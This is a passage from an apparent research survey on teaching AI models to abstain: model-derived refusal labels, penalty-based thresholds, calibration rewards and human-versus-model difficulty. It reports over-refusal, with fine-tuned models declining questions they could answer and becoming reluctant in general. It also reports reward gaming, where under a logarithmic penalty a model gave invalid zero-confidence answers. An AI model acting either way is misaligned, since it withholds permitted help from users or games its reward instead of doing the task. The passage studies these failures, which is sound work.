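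They then compared several possible causes using invented places. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After 10,000 invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 10.3 points with the realistic names and by 2.1 with the codes. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with codes. If the model were learning a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have done similar damage, because it knew nothing about any of these places beforehand. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the new facts interfere with stored facts about similar-looking things, so that learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model toward placing Milan there too.

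A defender of the habit explanation could reply that the model might learn to guess about codes while treating names as before. Even so, this experiment clearly favors the interference explanation for facts the model used to know. It matters less for Schulman's main claim, which is about questions the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues don't measure guessing on those questions, because they count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues do measure it, so their experiment is better evidence for the imitation argument.

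Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 passes, it answered 55.6% with the same accuracy, so the decline disappeared. Both explanations predict this, since the model has no guesses to imitate and learns no new facts that could interfere with its old ones.

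Correct answers fell fairly little, from 43.0% of all test questions to about 36.3%, while wrong answers fell from 57.0% to about 22.4%. So if the two models were otherwise alike, the ordinary model would have got about 84% of the declined questions wrong, compared with 57% if questions had been declined at random. However, Gekhman and colleagues didn't compare this with a confidence threshold on the ordinary model, which might have done as well without any abstention labels.

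### From sampled answers to labels

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, set out a complete procedure for making model-derived labels. They applied it to Llama-2-7b-chat, a version of Llama 2 made for conversation:

1. Sample ten answers from the model for each TriviaQA question.
2. Grade each answer by checking whether the reference answer appears in it.
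3. Compare the share of correct answers with a cut-off.
4. If the share reaches the cut-off, make one of the model's own correct answers the training target. Otherwise, make the target a fixed refusal saying that the question is beyond the model's knowledge.
5. Fine-tune the model on these questions and targets.

Using the model's own answers avoids the gap between writer and imitator, because the model is copying something it could already produce.

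The capital of Toledo District, in Belize, is Punta Gorda, but PaLM 2-S sometimes answered "Belmopan". If seven of a model's ten sampled answers were "Punta Gorda" and three were "Belmopan", its score would be 0.7. A cut-off of 0.5 would then train the model to answer "Punta Gorda", while a cut-off of 1.0 would train it to refuse.

If the model treats a hundred similar questions the same way, it gives about 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones under the lower cut-off, and abstains on all of them under the higher one. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, so the cut-off reflects a person's judgement about how many right answers are worth giving up to avoid a wrong one.

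Cheng and colleagues mostly used a cut-off of 1.0, which counts a question as unknown even if the model gets it right nine times in ten. After training, Llama-2-7b-chat handled up to 78.96% of test questions appropriately, either answering a known question correctly or declining an unknown one. Because this counts declining a question the model usually gets right as a success, the figure doesn't measure how many useful answers were lost through training.

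Fine-tuning on these labels also made the model decline some questions that counted as known by this strict standard. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model on pairs of responses to prefer the correct answer over a refusal for known questions, and a refusal over its own wrong answer for unknown ones. They also tried letting the user choose the cut-off. They labelled the data at every cut-off from 0.1 to 1.0 and put a confidence level before each question, so that users could change this number to make the model answer more or fewer questions.

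Other developers have used parts of this procedure. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta adopted a related idea for Llama 3, fine-tuning it on examples that fit what it had learned in pre-training. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares newer methods with R-Tuning, which sorts questions by whether the model answers them correctly and replaces the answers to the missed questions with "I don't know".

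An and colleagues score reliability from 0 to 100 by combining a helpfulness score and an abstention score. The helpfulness score is higher when a model still answers the questions it knew before fine-tuning and when its answers are right. The abstention score is higher when it declines the questions it didn't know and no others. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B had a reliability of 48.8 when a prompt told it to decline if unsure and 74.4 after R-Tuning, so training the model on its own errors was much more effective than asking it to abstain.

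Model-derived labels may even teach a model to decline some unanswerable questions, which seemed to require human labels. After R-Tuning, Llama 3 8B declined 98.1% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions and Qwen3 8B declined 82.6%, although neither had trained on answerability labels. However, a model can also raise this score by becoming more reluctant to answer in general, and Llama 3 became more reluctant. On Natural Questions, a set of questions from search-engine users, its helpfulness was 47.0 after R-Tuning, compared with 61.4 with only the prompt.

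### Labels near the cut-off

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers a question correctly. A question that it gets right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of ten correct answers out of ten. With a cut-off of 1.0, about a third of such questions will get an answer as their target and the rest will get a refusal, although the model is equally accurate on all of them. A lower cut-off moves the problem to different questions. With a cut-off of 0.5, 62% of the questions that the model gets right half the time will get an answer and 38% will get a refusal.

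Prompt wording adds more noise to the labels. Gekhman and colleagues found that when they used fewer than ten prompts per question, the model later correctly answered more of the questions labeled Unknown. Lucky guesses and badly formatted answers can also give a question the wrong label.

An and colleagues try to remove the doubtful labels with a method called GeoDe. They record whether the model correctly answers each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, then train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. The probe's boundary separates known from unknown questions, and they use distance from it as a measure of confidence. They apply the probe to the remaining questions, keep the quarter farthest from the boundary, and fine-tune the model to answer those on the known side and decline those on the unknown side.

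The results for Qwen3 8B show how much the choice of training questions matters:

| Training questions | Reliability on TriviaQA | Reliability on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, no filtering | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| R-Tuning, only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| GeoDe, farthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| GeoDe, middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| GeoDe, nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |

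Removing doubtful questions helps a little. GeoDe gains 2.6 points over R-Tuning on TriviaQA, and dropping questions with mixed answers achieves nearly half of that gain. Training on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary does surprisingly little damage, given how poor their labels are. The probe's AUROC on the questions nearest the boundary is below 0.6, which means it has less than a 60% chance of correctly ranking a known and an unknown question picked at random from this group. Guessing would give 50%.

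In GeoDe's final training set, a question gets "I don't know" because the probe predicts an error, whether or not the model made one. The labels therefore reflect the model's uncertainty more closely than a record of its mistakes would. But they depend on the probe measuring that uncertainty correctly, and An and colleagues have tested the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Dropping the borderline questions could make training less effective, because they can be the most useful ones to learn from. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S only on HighlyKnown questions, it answered 60.1% of MaybeKnown test questions correctly. When they fine-tuned it only on MaybeKnown questions, it answered 69.9% of those test questions correctly and did about as well as before on HighlyKnown ones. The experiment didn't let the model abstain, so it doesn't show which labels would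 work best for abstention. But it suggests that a strict cut-off could teach a model to decline questions it would otherwise have learned to answer.

### Finding the right answers

A model-derived label also requires someone to know the right answer. This is easy for trivia but much harder for hate speech, where the right answer would have to be set by majority vote. People then decide what counts as an error, even if nobody marks an input for abstention.

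Automatic grading can also be wrong. The string check that Cheng and colleagues used agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on part of TriviaQA. It would accept "Belmopan, not Punta Gorda" as a correct answer to the Toledo question because that answer contains "Punta Gorda".

Long answers are even harder to label. If a model knows some facts about a person's life and makes up others, replacing the whole biography with "I don't know" would throw away the correct part. Kang and colleagues point out that a better target would omit only what the model doesn't know, but such targets are difficult to write for thousands of examples, so they turned to rewards.

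Supporters can reply that they need the correct answers only during training. Once the model has learned to abstain, it can do so on questions that nobody has answered. Some methods avoid the answer key by sampling several answers from the model and labelling a question unknown if their meanings vary widely. Like vote entropy, these methods miss a mistake that the model repeats in every sample, such as answering "Belmopan" ten times out of ten.

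### Labels that expire

Model-derived labels describe a model at one point in its training, and later training can make them wrong. In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B about 95% of the new facts. If a developer had labelled those questions "I don't know" beforehand, nearly all the labels would be out of date after fine-tuning. The model also forgot roughly one in six of the known facts that weren't in the fine-tuning data, so labels marking those questions as answerable would be out of date too.

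Training on old labels recreates the problem with imitation, because the labels come from an earlier version of the model with different knowledge. The new version learns to abstain on questions it has since become able to answer and to guess on questions it can no longer answer.

These figures come from training designed to add thousands of new facts, and ordinary updates may do less damage. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its highest level and ended only 2.6 points below where it had started. They also reduced forgetting by penalizing changes from the output probabilities of an earlier version of the model. This cut the loss in the main experiment from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

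A developer can also make new labels after each update. This takes computing time but no new human judgements, as long as the answer key is still correct. Gekhman and colleagues ran the model 170 times for each question, or more than 15 million times for the whole dataset. Ten samples per question would take much less computing time, although the labels would be noisier.

### Topics or limits?

Even perfect labels don't guarantee that the model learns the right rule. Suppose a model gets most questions about small towns wrong and most questions about films right. Its labels will contain many refusals for towns and few for films. The model could fit them fairly well by learning to decline all questions about small towns, including those it could answer. This is the same problem as Goldberg's "never answer questions about people", except that the model's errors determine the topic instead of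 a person.

Kang and colleagues' results don't rule this out. Their model declined more often as questions became less familiar, but it would also have done so if it had learned which topics tend to be unfamiliar.

Results on other kinds of question are some evidence against a simple topic rule. An and colleagues took models that had learned to abstain on TriviaQA and tested them on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, where errors come from misreading the passage rather than from missing knowledge. Without abstention training, the model got 28.8% of these questions wrong. After R-Tuning, it declined about 27% of them, and comparing the totals before and after suggests that it would have got around 62% of the declined questions wrong, more than twice the rate expected from declining at random.

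A list of difficult trivia topics probably wouldn't produce that result. But a long or confusing passage also looks difficult, and the model could have responded to that without estimating its own chance of being wrong. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need questions that look equally hard but that the model answers with very different accuracy.

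## The case for pricing mistakes instead of labelling abstentions

Under pricing, a designer decides how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and the system abstains whenever answering has a higher expected loss than abstaining. Supporters think this means nobody needs to mark inputs for abstention.

### Chow's rule

The basic rule takes its name from C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs *a*. If the model's most probable answer has probability *p* of being correct, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and no other answer is cheaper. Abstaining costs less than answering when *a* is below 1 − *p*, so the system should abstain when

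$$p < 1-a$$

If *a* is 0.2, an error is five times as bad as an abstention and the threshold is 0.8. When the breed classifier gives "Husky" a probability of 70%, answering has an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for abstaining, so it should abstain. At 90%, the expected loss from answering falls to 0.1, so it should answer. If *a* were 0.75 or more, abstaining would never be better than answering, because a random guess among four breeds is right a quarter of the time.

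Chow's rule can disagree with a classifier trained on hand-made abstention labels. In the region where annotators labelled 42% of the tumours malignant, 38% benign and 20% abstention, that classifier learned to answer "malignant". If the tumours marked for abstention are malignant as often as the rest, the probability of malignancy is 42/80, or 52.5%, and answering "malignant" has an expected loss of 0.475. Chow's rule abstains when *a* is 0.2, because the expected loss from answering is higher than *a*.

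The same reasoning applies when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 1 for missing a malignant tumour, 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.05 for passing the case to a doctor. If the probability of malignancy is *m*, the expected penalty is *m* for answering "benign" and 0.1(1 − *m*) for answering "malignant". Both are above 0.05 when *m* is between 5% and 50%, so the system should abstain in that range. It should therefore abstain when the tumour is 90% likely to be benign, but answer "malignant" when the tumour is only 60% likely to be malignant.

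A price also shows whether a given amount of abstention is worthwhile. With coverage φ and selective risk *R*, the average cost per input is

$$\phi R + a(1-\phi)$$

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of *a*. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 experiment, the network's average loss was 0.0646 when it answered every image. When it abstained below a confidence threshold, its average loss was 0.0072 + 0.2144*a*, which is lower only if *a* is less than about 0.27. Someone who thinks an abstention is a third as bad as an error should therefore prefer the network that always answers.

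### Thresholds and training losses

A designer can leave a finished model unchanged and apply Chow's rule to its confidence. If the penalty for mistakes changes later, only the threshold has to change. The designer can instead build the penalty into the training loss, so that the model learns when to answer while it learns what to answer. Schuster calls the first design attached abstention and the second merged abstention.

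Researchers have long built classifiers that learn prediction and rejection together. Bartlett and Wegkamp adapted a standard training loss to include a reject option in 2008, and Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a deep network to predict and reject together in 2019. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) highlight a 2023 finding by Feng and co-workers that a classifier trained to reject can get better results because it classifies better, even if it is no better at choosing what to reject.

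### Stating the price in the question

Most tests of language models give the same score to a wrong answer and to "I don't know". In Chow's terms, *a* is 1, so a guess can only help the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), led by Adam Kalai of OpenAI, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who select models by these scores will favour models that guess.

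The paper proposes adding a confidence target *t* to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns more than abstaining when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by 1 − *t* reduces this to *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The condition *p* > *t* is Chow's rule with *a* = 1 − *t*, so the earlier value of *a* = 0.2 corresponds to a target of 80% and a penalty of 4 points.

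Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The paper adds that the question should state the penalty, so that the same model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is heavy. Without a stated penalty, a model that often abstains will do better under a heavy penalty and one that often guesses will do better under a light one, but neither can adapt.

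Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four leading models and 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores when a wrong answer loses 1 point:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
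|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty improved every model's score without any training. The consistency check improved the scores further, although it would have looked harmful on an ordinary accuracy test because it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%.

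The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered too often because they overestimated their chances of being right. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Someone also has to choose the penalty for a mistake. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a mistake about how many people an elevator can carry, and that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Pricing mistakes therefore replaces thousands of judgements about inputs with a few, sometimes difficult, judgements about consequences.

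### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can also use scores like these as rewards in reinforcement learning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a confidence *q* along with each answer. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the model's true chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is highest, at *p*², when it states *q* = *p*. The model therefore gains both from stating its confidence accurately and from finding better answers.

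The reward never mentions abstention, but it is closely related to pricing. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*, and that the system answers when *q* is above *t*. The average score over all values of *t* between 0 and 1 is

$$\int_0^q c\,dt+\int_q^1 t\,dt = qc+\frac{1-q^2}{2}=\frac{1+R}{2}$$

Training for a higher *R* is therefore the same as training for a higher average score across all possible prices, weighted equally. A developer can train the model before knowing the price and choose the threshold later.

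Like the squared penalty, a logarithmic penalty encourages accurate confidence, but it can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher expected reward than a real attempt. At a 34% chance of success, an attempt with accurate confidence has an expected reward of about 0.12 under the squared penalty and −0.30 under the logarithmic one. A wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0 under both. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy prediction task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its calibration was nearly perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the squared penalty, it answered 34.4% of the items correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the squared penalty having an upper limit of 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

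Later work keeps the squared penalty but changes where the confidence comes from. For example, *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence stated in the model's reasoning as well as confidence in the final answer.

### Does training a model to abstain help?

Other methods set a reward for the abstention itself. TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method from 2026, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If an abstention earns *r* points instead, and *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* − (1 − *p*) > *r*, or *p* > (1 + *r*)/2. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore produce thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

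Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with a confidence threshold applied to the same model before TruthRL training. They used three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA). TruthRL produces a model with fixed coverage, so they adjusted the threshold until both systems answered the same number of questions.

Without that adjustment, the results could mislead. Suppose one system answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first makes very few errors and the second gives many more correct answers, but we can't tell from this which is better at abstaining, since the second might also reach 99% accuracy on the 5% of answers it is most confident in.

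At equal coverage *c*, one system can have a lower risk than another only by giving better answers or by declining more of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues separate these effects:

$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ measures answering ability. It is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ measures distinguishing ability. It is the share of declined questions that the starting model had got wrong.

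For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, coverage was 72.7%, so each system would answer 727 of 1,000 questions and decline 273. The reported figures imply that the starting model would get about 398 wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of ten sampled answers vary, would catch 237 of those errors. That leaves 161 errors in 727 answers, a risk of 22.1%. TruthRL would catch 235 and correct a net 45 more, which leaves 118 errors and a risk of 16.2%. TruthRL made fewer mistakes but was no better at choosing which questions to decline.

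The averages over all nine combinations of model and question set show the same pattern. The starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those that the semantic entropy threshold declined, but only 59.5% of those declined using a weaker confidence score based on the probabilities of the answer's words. Someone who compared TruthRL with only the weaker score would conclude that TruthRL had learned to abstain unusually well.

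If the advantage comes from better answers, ordinary training for accuracy should provide it too. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method they call TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They first rewarded the model only for correct answers, and then put a threshold on its confidence. They compared it with TruthRL, with R-Tuning, which uses model-derived labels, and with UCPO, another reinforcement learning method. The table shows average selective risk, with each column at the coverage of the method it names:

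| System | R-Tuning's coverage | TruthRL's coverage (*r* = 0) | UCPO's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method trained to abstain | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Starting model, semantic entropy | 23.6% | 31.3% | 24.6% |
| Starting model, probe | 24.8% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| TAPS, semantic entropy | 22.8% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| TAPS, probe | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the starting model beat R-Tuning and UCPO. This counts against model-derived labels, although the R-Tuning set-up may have been a weak form of them. For questions the model had missed, R-Tuning trained it to give the correct answer and then state that it was unsure, which may have encouraged guessing.

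The result against TruthRL is much closer. Over three abstention rewards, TAPS with a probe had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. All of that advantage came from Qwen3 8B, where its risk was about 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher.

TAPS still needs an answer key, both to train for accuracy and to fit the probe. But with an answer key, the designer can decide later how sure the model must be before it answers, whereas "I don't know" labels fix that threshold in advance.

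Changing the reward for abstaining during training gave little control over how often models answered. The three TruthRL rewards should have moved the confidence threshold for answering from 25% to 75%, but coverage changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, coverage rose when it should have fallen, from 38% when abstaining lost half a point to 46% when it earned half a point.

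In a separate test, the model answered nearly everything when an abstention and a wrong answer both scored −1, as it should. Raising the abstention score to −0.9 sharply reduced coverage, although the model should then have declined only questions on which it had less than a 5% chance of being right. Further increases had little consistent effect. The abstention score was therefore a poor guide to what the model learned, while a threshold applied afterwards could be set to give any coverage.

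Some evidence suggests that learning to abstain can help. Zhang and colleagues found that combining a probe with TruthRL on Qwen3 8B sometimes worked better than TAPS at low coverage. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama, though a probe refitted after training still performed well. The case for separating answers from abstentions rests only on tests of fairly small models on short factual questions.

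### Handing the input to a person

So far, *a* has been the same for every input. If a person answers whatever the model declines, the cost of abstaining depends on how likely that person is to be wrong. Let *h* be the person's chance of error on an input and *k* the cost of their time. The system should hand over the input when

$$1-p>h+k$$

Suppose the breed classifier is 70% confident about each of two photographs, and *k* is 0.05. One shows a dog in the snow whose breed people get wrong only 2% of the time. Handing it over has an expected loss of 0.07, much less than the 0.3 expected from the model's answer. The other shows a puppy whose breed people get wrong half the time. Handing it over has an expected loss of 0.55, so the model should answer.

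A mismatch between human and model difficulty is a problem for hand-made abstention labels, but it is an advantage when mistakes are penalised instead. If people and the model failed on exactly the same inputs, handing inputs to people would achieve nothing. Human-judged difficulty still matters because it helps set the penalty for abstaining, but if people find an input hard, that is a reason for the model to keep it.

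Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, measured the possible gain on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The task was to say whether a picture contained an animal. Individual people were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Choosing perfectly between them for each picture would have given 99.4%, so both were wrong on only 0.6% of the pictures. The person was therefore right on nearly four-fifths of the pictures that the model got wrong. (The correct labels came from agreement among volunteers, which may flatter people, because a picture that fools most volunteers can end up with the wrong label.)

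No real system can choose perfectly which pictures to hand over to people. Bondi and colleagues used a simpler rule, handing over a picture when the model's score fell within a range they had selected using past human answers. They chose to hand over 1% of the pictures, which still improved the expected accuracy.

However, people's past answers may not predict how accurately they will judge pictures that a model passes to them. Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people to judge 80 pictures that the model had declined, and varied what they were told about each one. People were significantly more accurate when they were told that the model had deferred but weren't shown its prediction. The person's error rate, and so the right price for abstaining, depends partly on what the system tells them when it defers.

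### Confident mistakes

Chow's rule minimizes expected loss if *p* is the true probability of being right. In practice, the system has only a confidence score, and any flaw in that score carries over to its abstentions. A penalty-based loss or reward doesn't avoid this problem, because the model still has to learn which inputs it is likely to get wrong.

The Stanford AI Lab gives a medical example from work by Jones, Sagawa and colleagues. Doctors often treat pleural effusion, which is excess fluid around the lungs, by inserting a chest drain. Many X-rays of patients with the condition therefore show a drain, while most other X-rays don't. A model can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It will then confidently rule out the condition in patients who have it but haven't been treated, although they most need a diagnosis.

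Good average calibration doesn't prevent this. Suppose 1,000 X-rays show no drain and 50 of those patients have an effusion. A model that relies only on drains might predict "no effusion" with 95% confidence for all 1,000. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but with *a* at 0.2 it answers every time and misses all 50 patients. A threshold above 95% would make it abstain on all 1,000. No value of *a* can separate the 50 from the rest, because the model gives them all the same score.

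Jones and colleagues tested confidence thresholds on five datasets where models tend to learn shortcuts of this kind. Average accuracy rose reliably as the models answered fewer inputs, but accuracy for the worst-affected group often did not rise. It fell on the task of classifying hair color in a dataset of faces. On the chest X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and never improved by more than 10 points until coverage was very low. The researchers had selected the X-rays to strengthen the link between drains and effusion, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary hospital.

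They also explained how abstaining can make a group's accuracy worse. An answer's margin is the model's confidence in it, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. A confidence threshold removes the answers with margins near zero and keeps the rest. For many common distributions of margins, including the bell curve, this raises the group's accuracy if it started above 50% and lowers it if it started below. For example, if the margins follow a bell curve and 40% are positive, keeping only the answers with margins more than one standard deviation from zero lowers accuracy from 40% to about 32%.

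Supporters of pricing can reply that the confidence score is at fault, and that a designer can replace it without changing the price. But better scores may require the kind of human knowledge that pricing was supposed to make unnecessary. Jones and colleagues' most promising remedy was to train the model to do well on its worst group before adding a threshold. This requires someone to know that untreated patients are a separate group and to mark which training X-rays belong to it. Those marks describe the patients, and the costs still determine when the model abstains.

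Language models can take similar shortcuts. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to name a company's chief executive from a set of documents. If the documents don't mention one, the model may confidently repeat a name it memorised in training, and may give the same name every time. The paper's method replaces the names in the question and documents with invented ones and checks whether the answer changes to match. On a benchmark of misleading or insufficient documents, GPT-5.1 abstained on 16% of the questions when the signal was disagreement among repeated answers, and on 70% when it was the name test.

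## How far human and model difficulty agree

Schuster claims that samples that are hard for the algorithm are often easy for an expert, and vice versa. Researchers can test this by ranking the same inputs by how hard they are for people and by how hard they are for a model. They have done this with photographs, sentences, word puzzles and exam questions. Most report a Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

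Suppose both measures of difficulty follow bell curves. If their correlation is 0.24 and two inputs are picked at random, the input that is harder for people is also harder for the model about 58% of the time. With a correlation of 0.55, this rises to about 69%, compared with 50% if the two measures were unrelated.

### Photographs that divide people

Singh and Pakrashi hypothesized that models should be less certain about images on which people disagree. They compared the confidence and entropy of each of eight networks with the entropy of the human votes. The strength of the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H (everyday objects) and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+ (facial expressions).

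The average entropy of all eight networks had a correlation of 0.36 with human disagreement on CIFAR-10H and 0.57 on FER+, slightly better than the best single network. Disagreement among the networks' chosen labels had weaker correlations, at 0.32 and 0.42. This measure is zero whenever all eight choose the same label, so it can't rank the 83.5% of CIFAR-10H images on which they did.

They also sorted the images by whether all the people agreed and whether all the networks agreed:

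| | CIFAR-10H, networks agree | CIFAR-10H, networks disagree | FER+, networks agree | FER+, networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree | 3,310 | 255 | 815 | 186 |
| People disagree | 5,044 | 1,391 | 1,195 | 1,376 |

When people disagreed, the networks were about three times as likely to disagree as when people agreed. On CIFAR-10H, the networks disagreed on 21.6% of the images that people disagreed on and 7.2% of the others. On FER+, the figures were 53.5% and 18.6%.

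Disagreement among the networks is a fairly good sign that people will disagree too. In the table, when the networks disagreed, people also disagreed on 85% of the CIFAR-10H images and 88% of the FER+ faces. Agreement among the networks is of little use for predicting whether people will agree, because people still disagreed about 60% of the time on both datasets when the networks agreed.

Singh and Pakrashi add the two matching cells and get an alignment of 47.0% on CIFAR-10H and 61.3% on FER+. These figures look low partly because people were unanimous far less often than the networks. Given how often each side was unanimous, the highest possible alignment was 52.1% on CIFAR-10H and 71.8% on FER+, and matching the images at random would have given 40.4% and 47.2%. Both results are a little over halfway from random to the maximum, so by this standard people and networks align about equally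 well on the two datasets.

A single dissenting vote out of 51 counts as disagreement, so many of the 5,044 images in the largest cell were labelled the same way by nearly everyone. The average vote entropy on CIFAR-10H is 0.075, roughly what results when two people dissent by choosing the same label, and most of the contested images are well below that average.

Most of the networks were wrong on only 8 of those 5,044 images. Singh and Pakrashi call it a critical failure when models decide confidently where people would ask for expert review. That makes sense if abstaining is meant to flag ambiguity, but if it is meant to avoid errors, the networks were right to answer. Abstaining on all 5,044 images would have left half the dataset unanswered to prevent 8 mistakes.

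In FER+, by contrast, most of the eight networks gave the wrong label to 600 of the 2,571 faces that divided people, or 23%. On these faces, the error rate was 9% when all the networks agreed and 36% when they disagreed, so their disagreement helped to find the errors. However, "wrong" here means different from the human majority, so some of these errors may be labels that nearly half the raters chose.

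A confidence threshold also removes some of the ambiguity, though Singh and Pakrashi emphasize how much remains. When they kept only images with an average confidence above 0.95, the mean entropy of the human votes fell from 0.247 to 0.156 on FER+ and from 0.075 to 0.057 on CIFAR-10H. This implies that the rejected images had mean entropies of about 0.33 and 0.17, two to three times those of the images that passed. Many images that people disagreed about still passed.

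Human and network difficulty agreed more closely for whole classes than for individual images. People disagreed most about fear, disgust and contempt in FER+, and about deer and cats in CIFAR-10H. The networks' disagreement followed the same order. So the classes that are hard for people may also be hard for a model, even if the hard images within each class differ.

Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the correlation was higher on FER+ because they trained the FER+ networks on majority votes, whereas the CIFAR-10 training images had one label each. But the datasets also differ in subject, number of raters and amount of disagreement, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference explains the higher correlation.

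### Sentences that divide people

Some earlier research on text found more agreement. Lalor and co-workers (2018) found that models tended to give the right answer less probability on items people had trouble with. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, cite this result as an example of a common assumption that human disagreement and model difficulty are nearly the same thing, then test it on a wider range of models.

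They used 29 language models. Twenty-four were versions of BERT, an early family of fairly small models, and five were newer models with about a billion parameters. They trained the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on ChaosNLI, whose items come from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI. The table shows the correlation between human vote entropy and four of their eleven measures of model difficulty:

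| Measure of model difficulty | SNLI, BERT models | SNLI, newer models | MNLI, BERT models | MNLI, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the models | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Average entropy of their probabilities | 0.39 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Share of models that gave the wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Low probability for the right answer during training | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

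The last measure is very similar to the score Varshney and colleagues used. The first two don't need an answer key, and they usually matched human disagreement less well than the others. Mickus and colleagues explain that these two measures can't distinguish a confident mistake shared by the models from a confident success.

They also compared the items that most models got wrong with those that most got right. On SNLI, people disagreed more about a random item from the first group than about a random item from the second in 72% of comparisons for the BERT models and 67% for the newer ones. On MNLI, the figures were 58% and 61%. These percentages are AUROC values, so human disagreement predicted the models' errors better than chance on both datasets, but not very accurately.

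Even this link partly results from how correctness is defined, because the "right" answer is the one most people chose. If 55% of people say that a sentence follows and 45% say that it doesn't, a model that agrees with the 45% is marked wrong. Undisputed items have no such popular minority view, so some of the extra errors on contested items may be reasonable answers.

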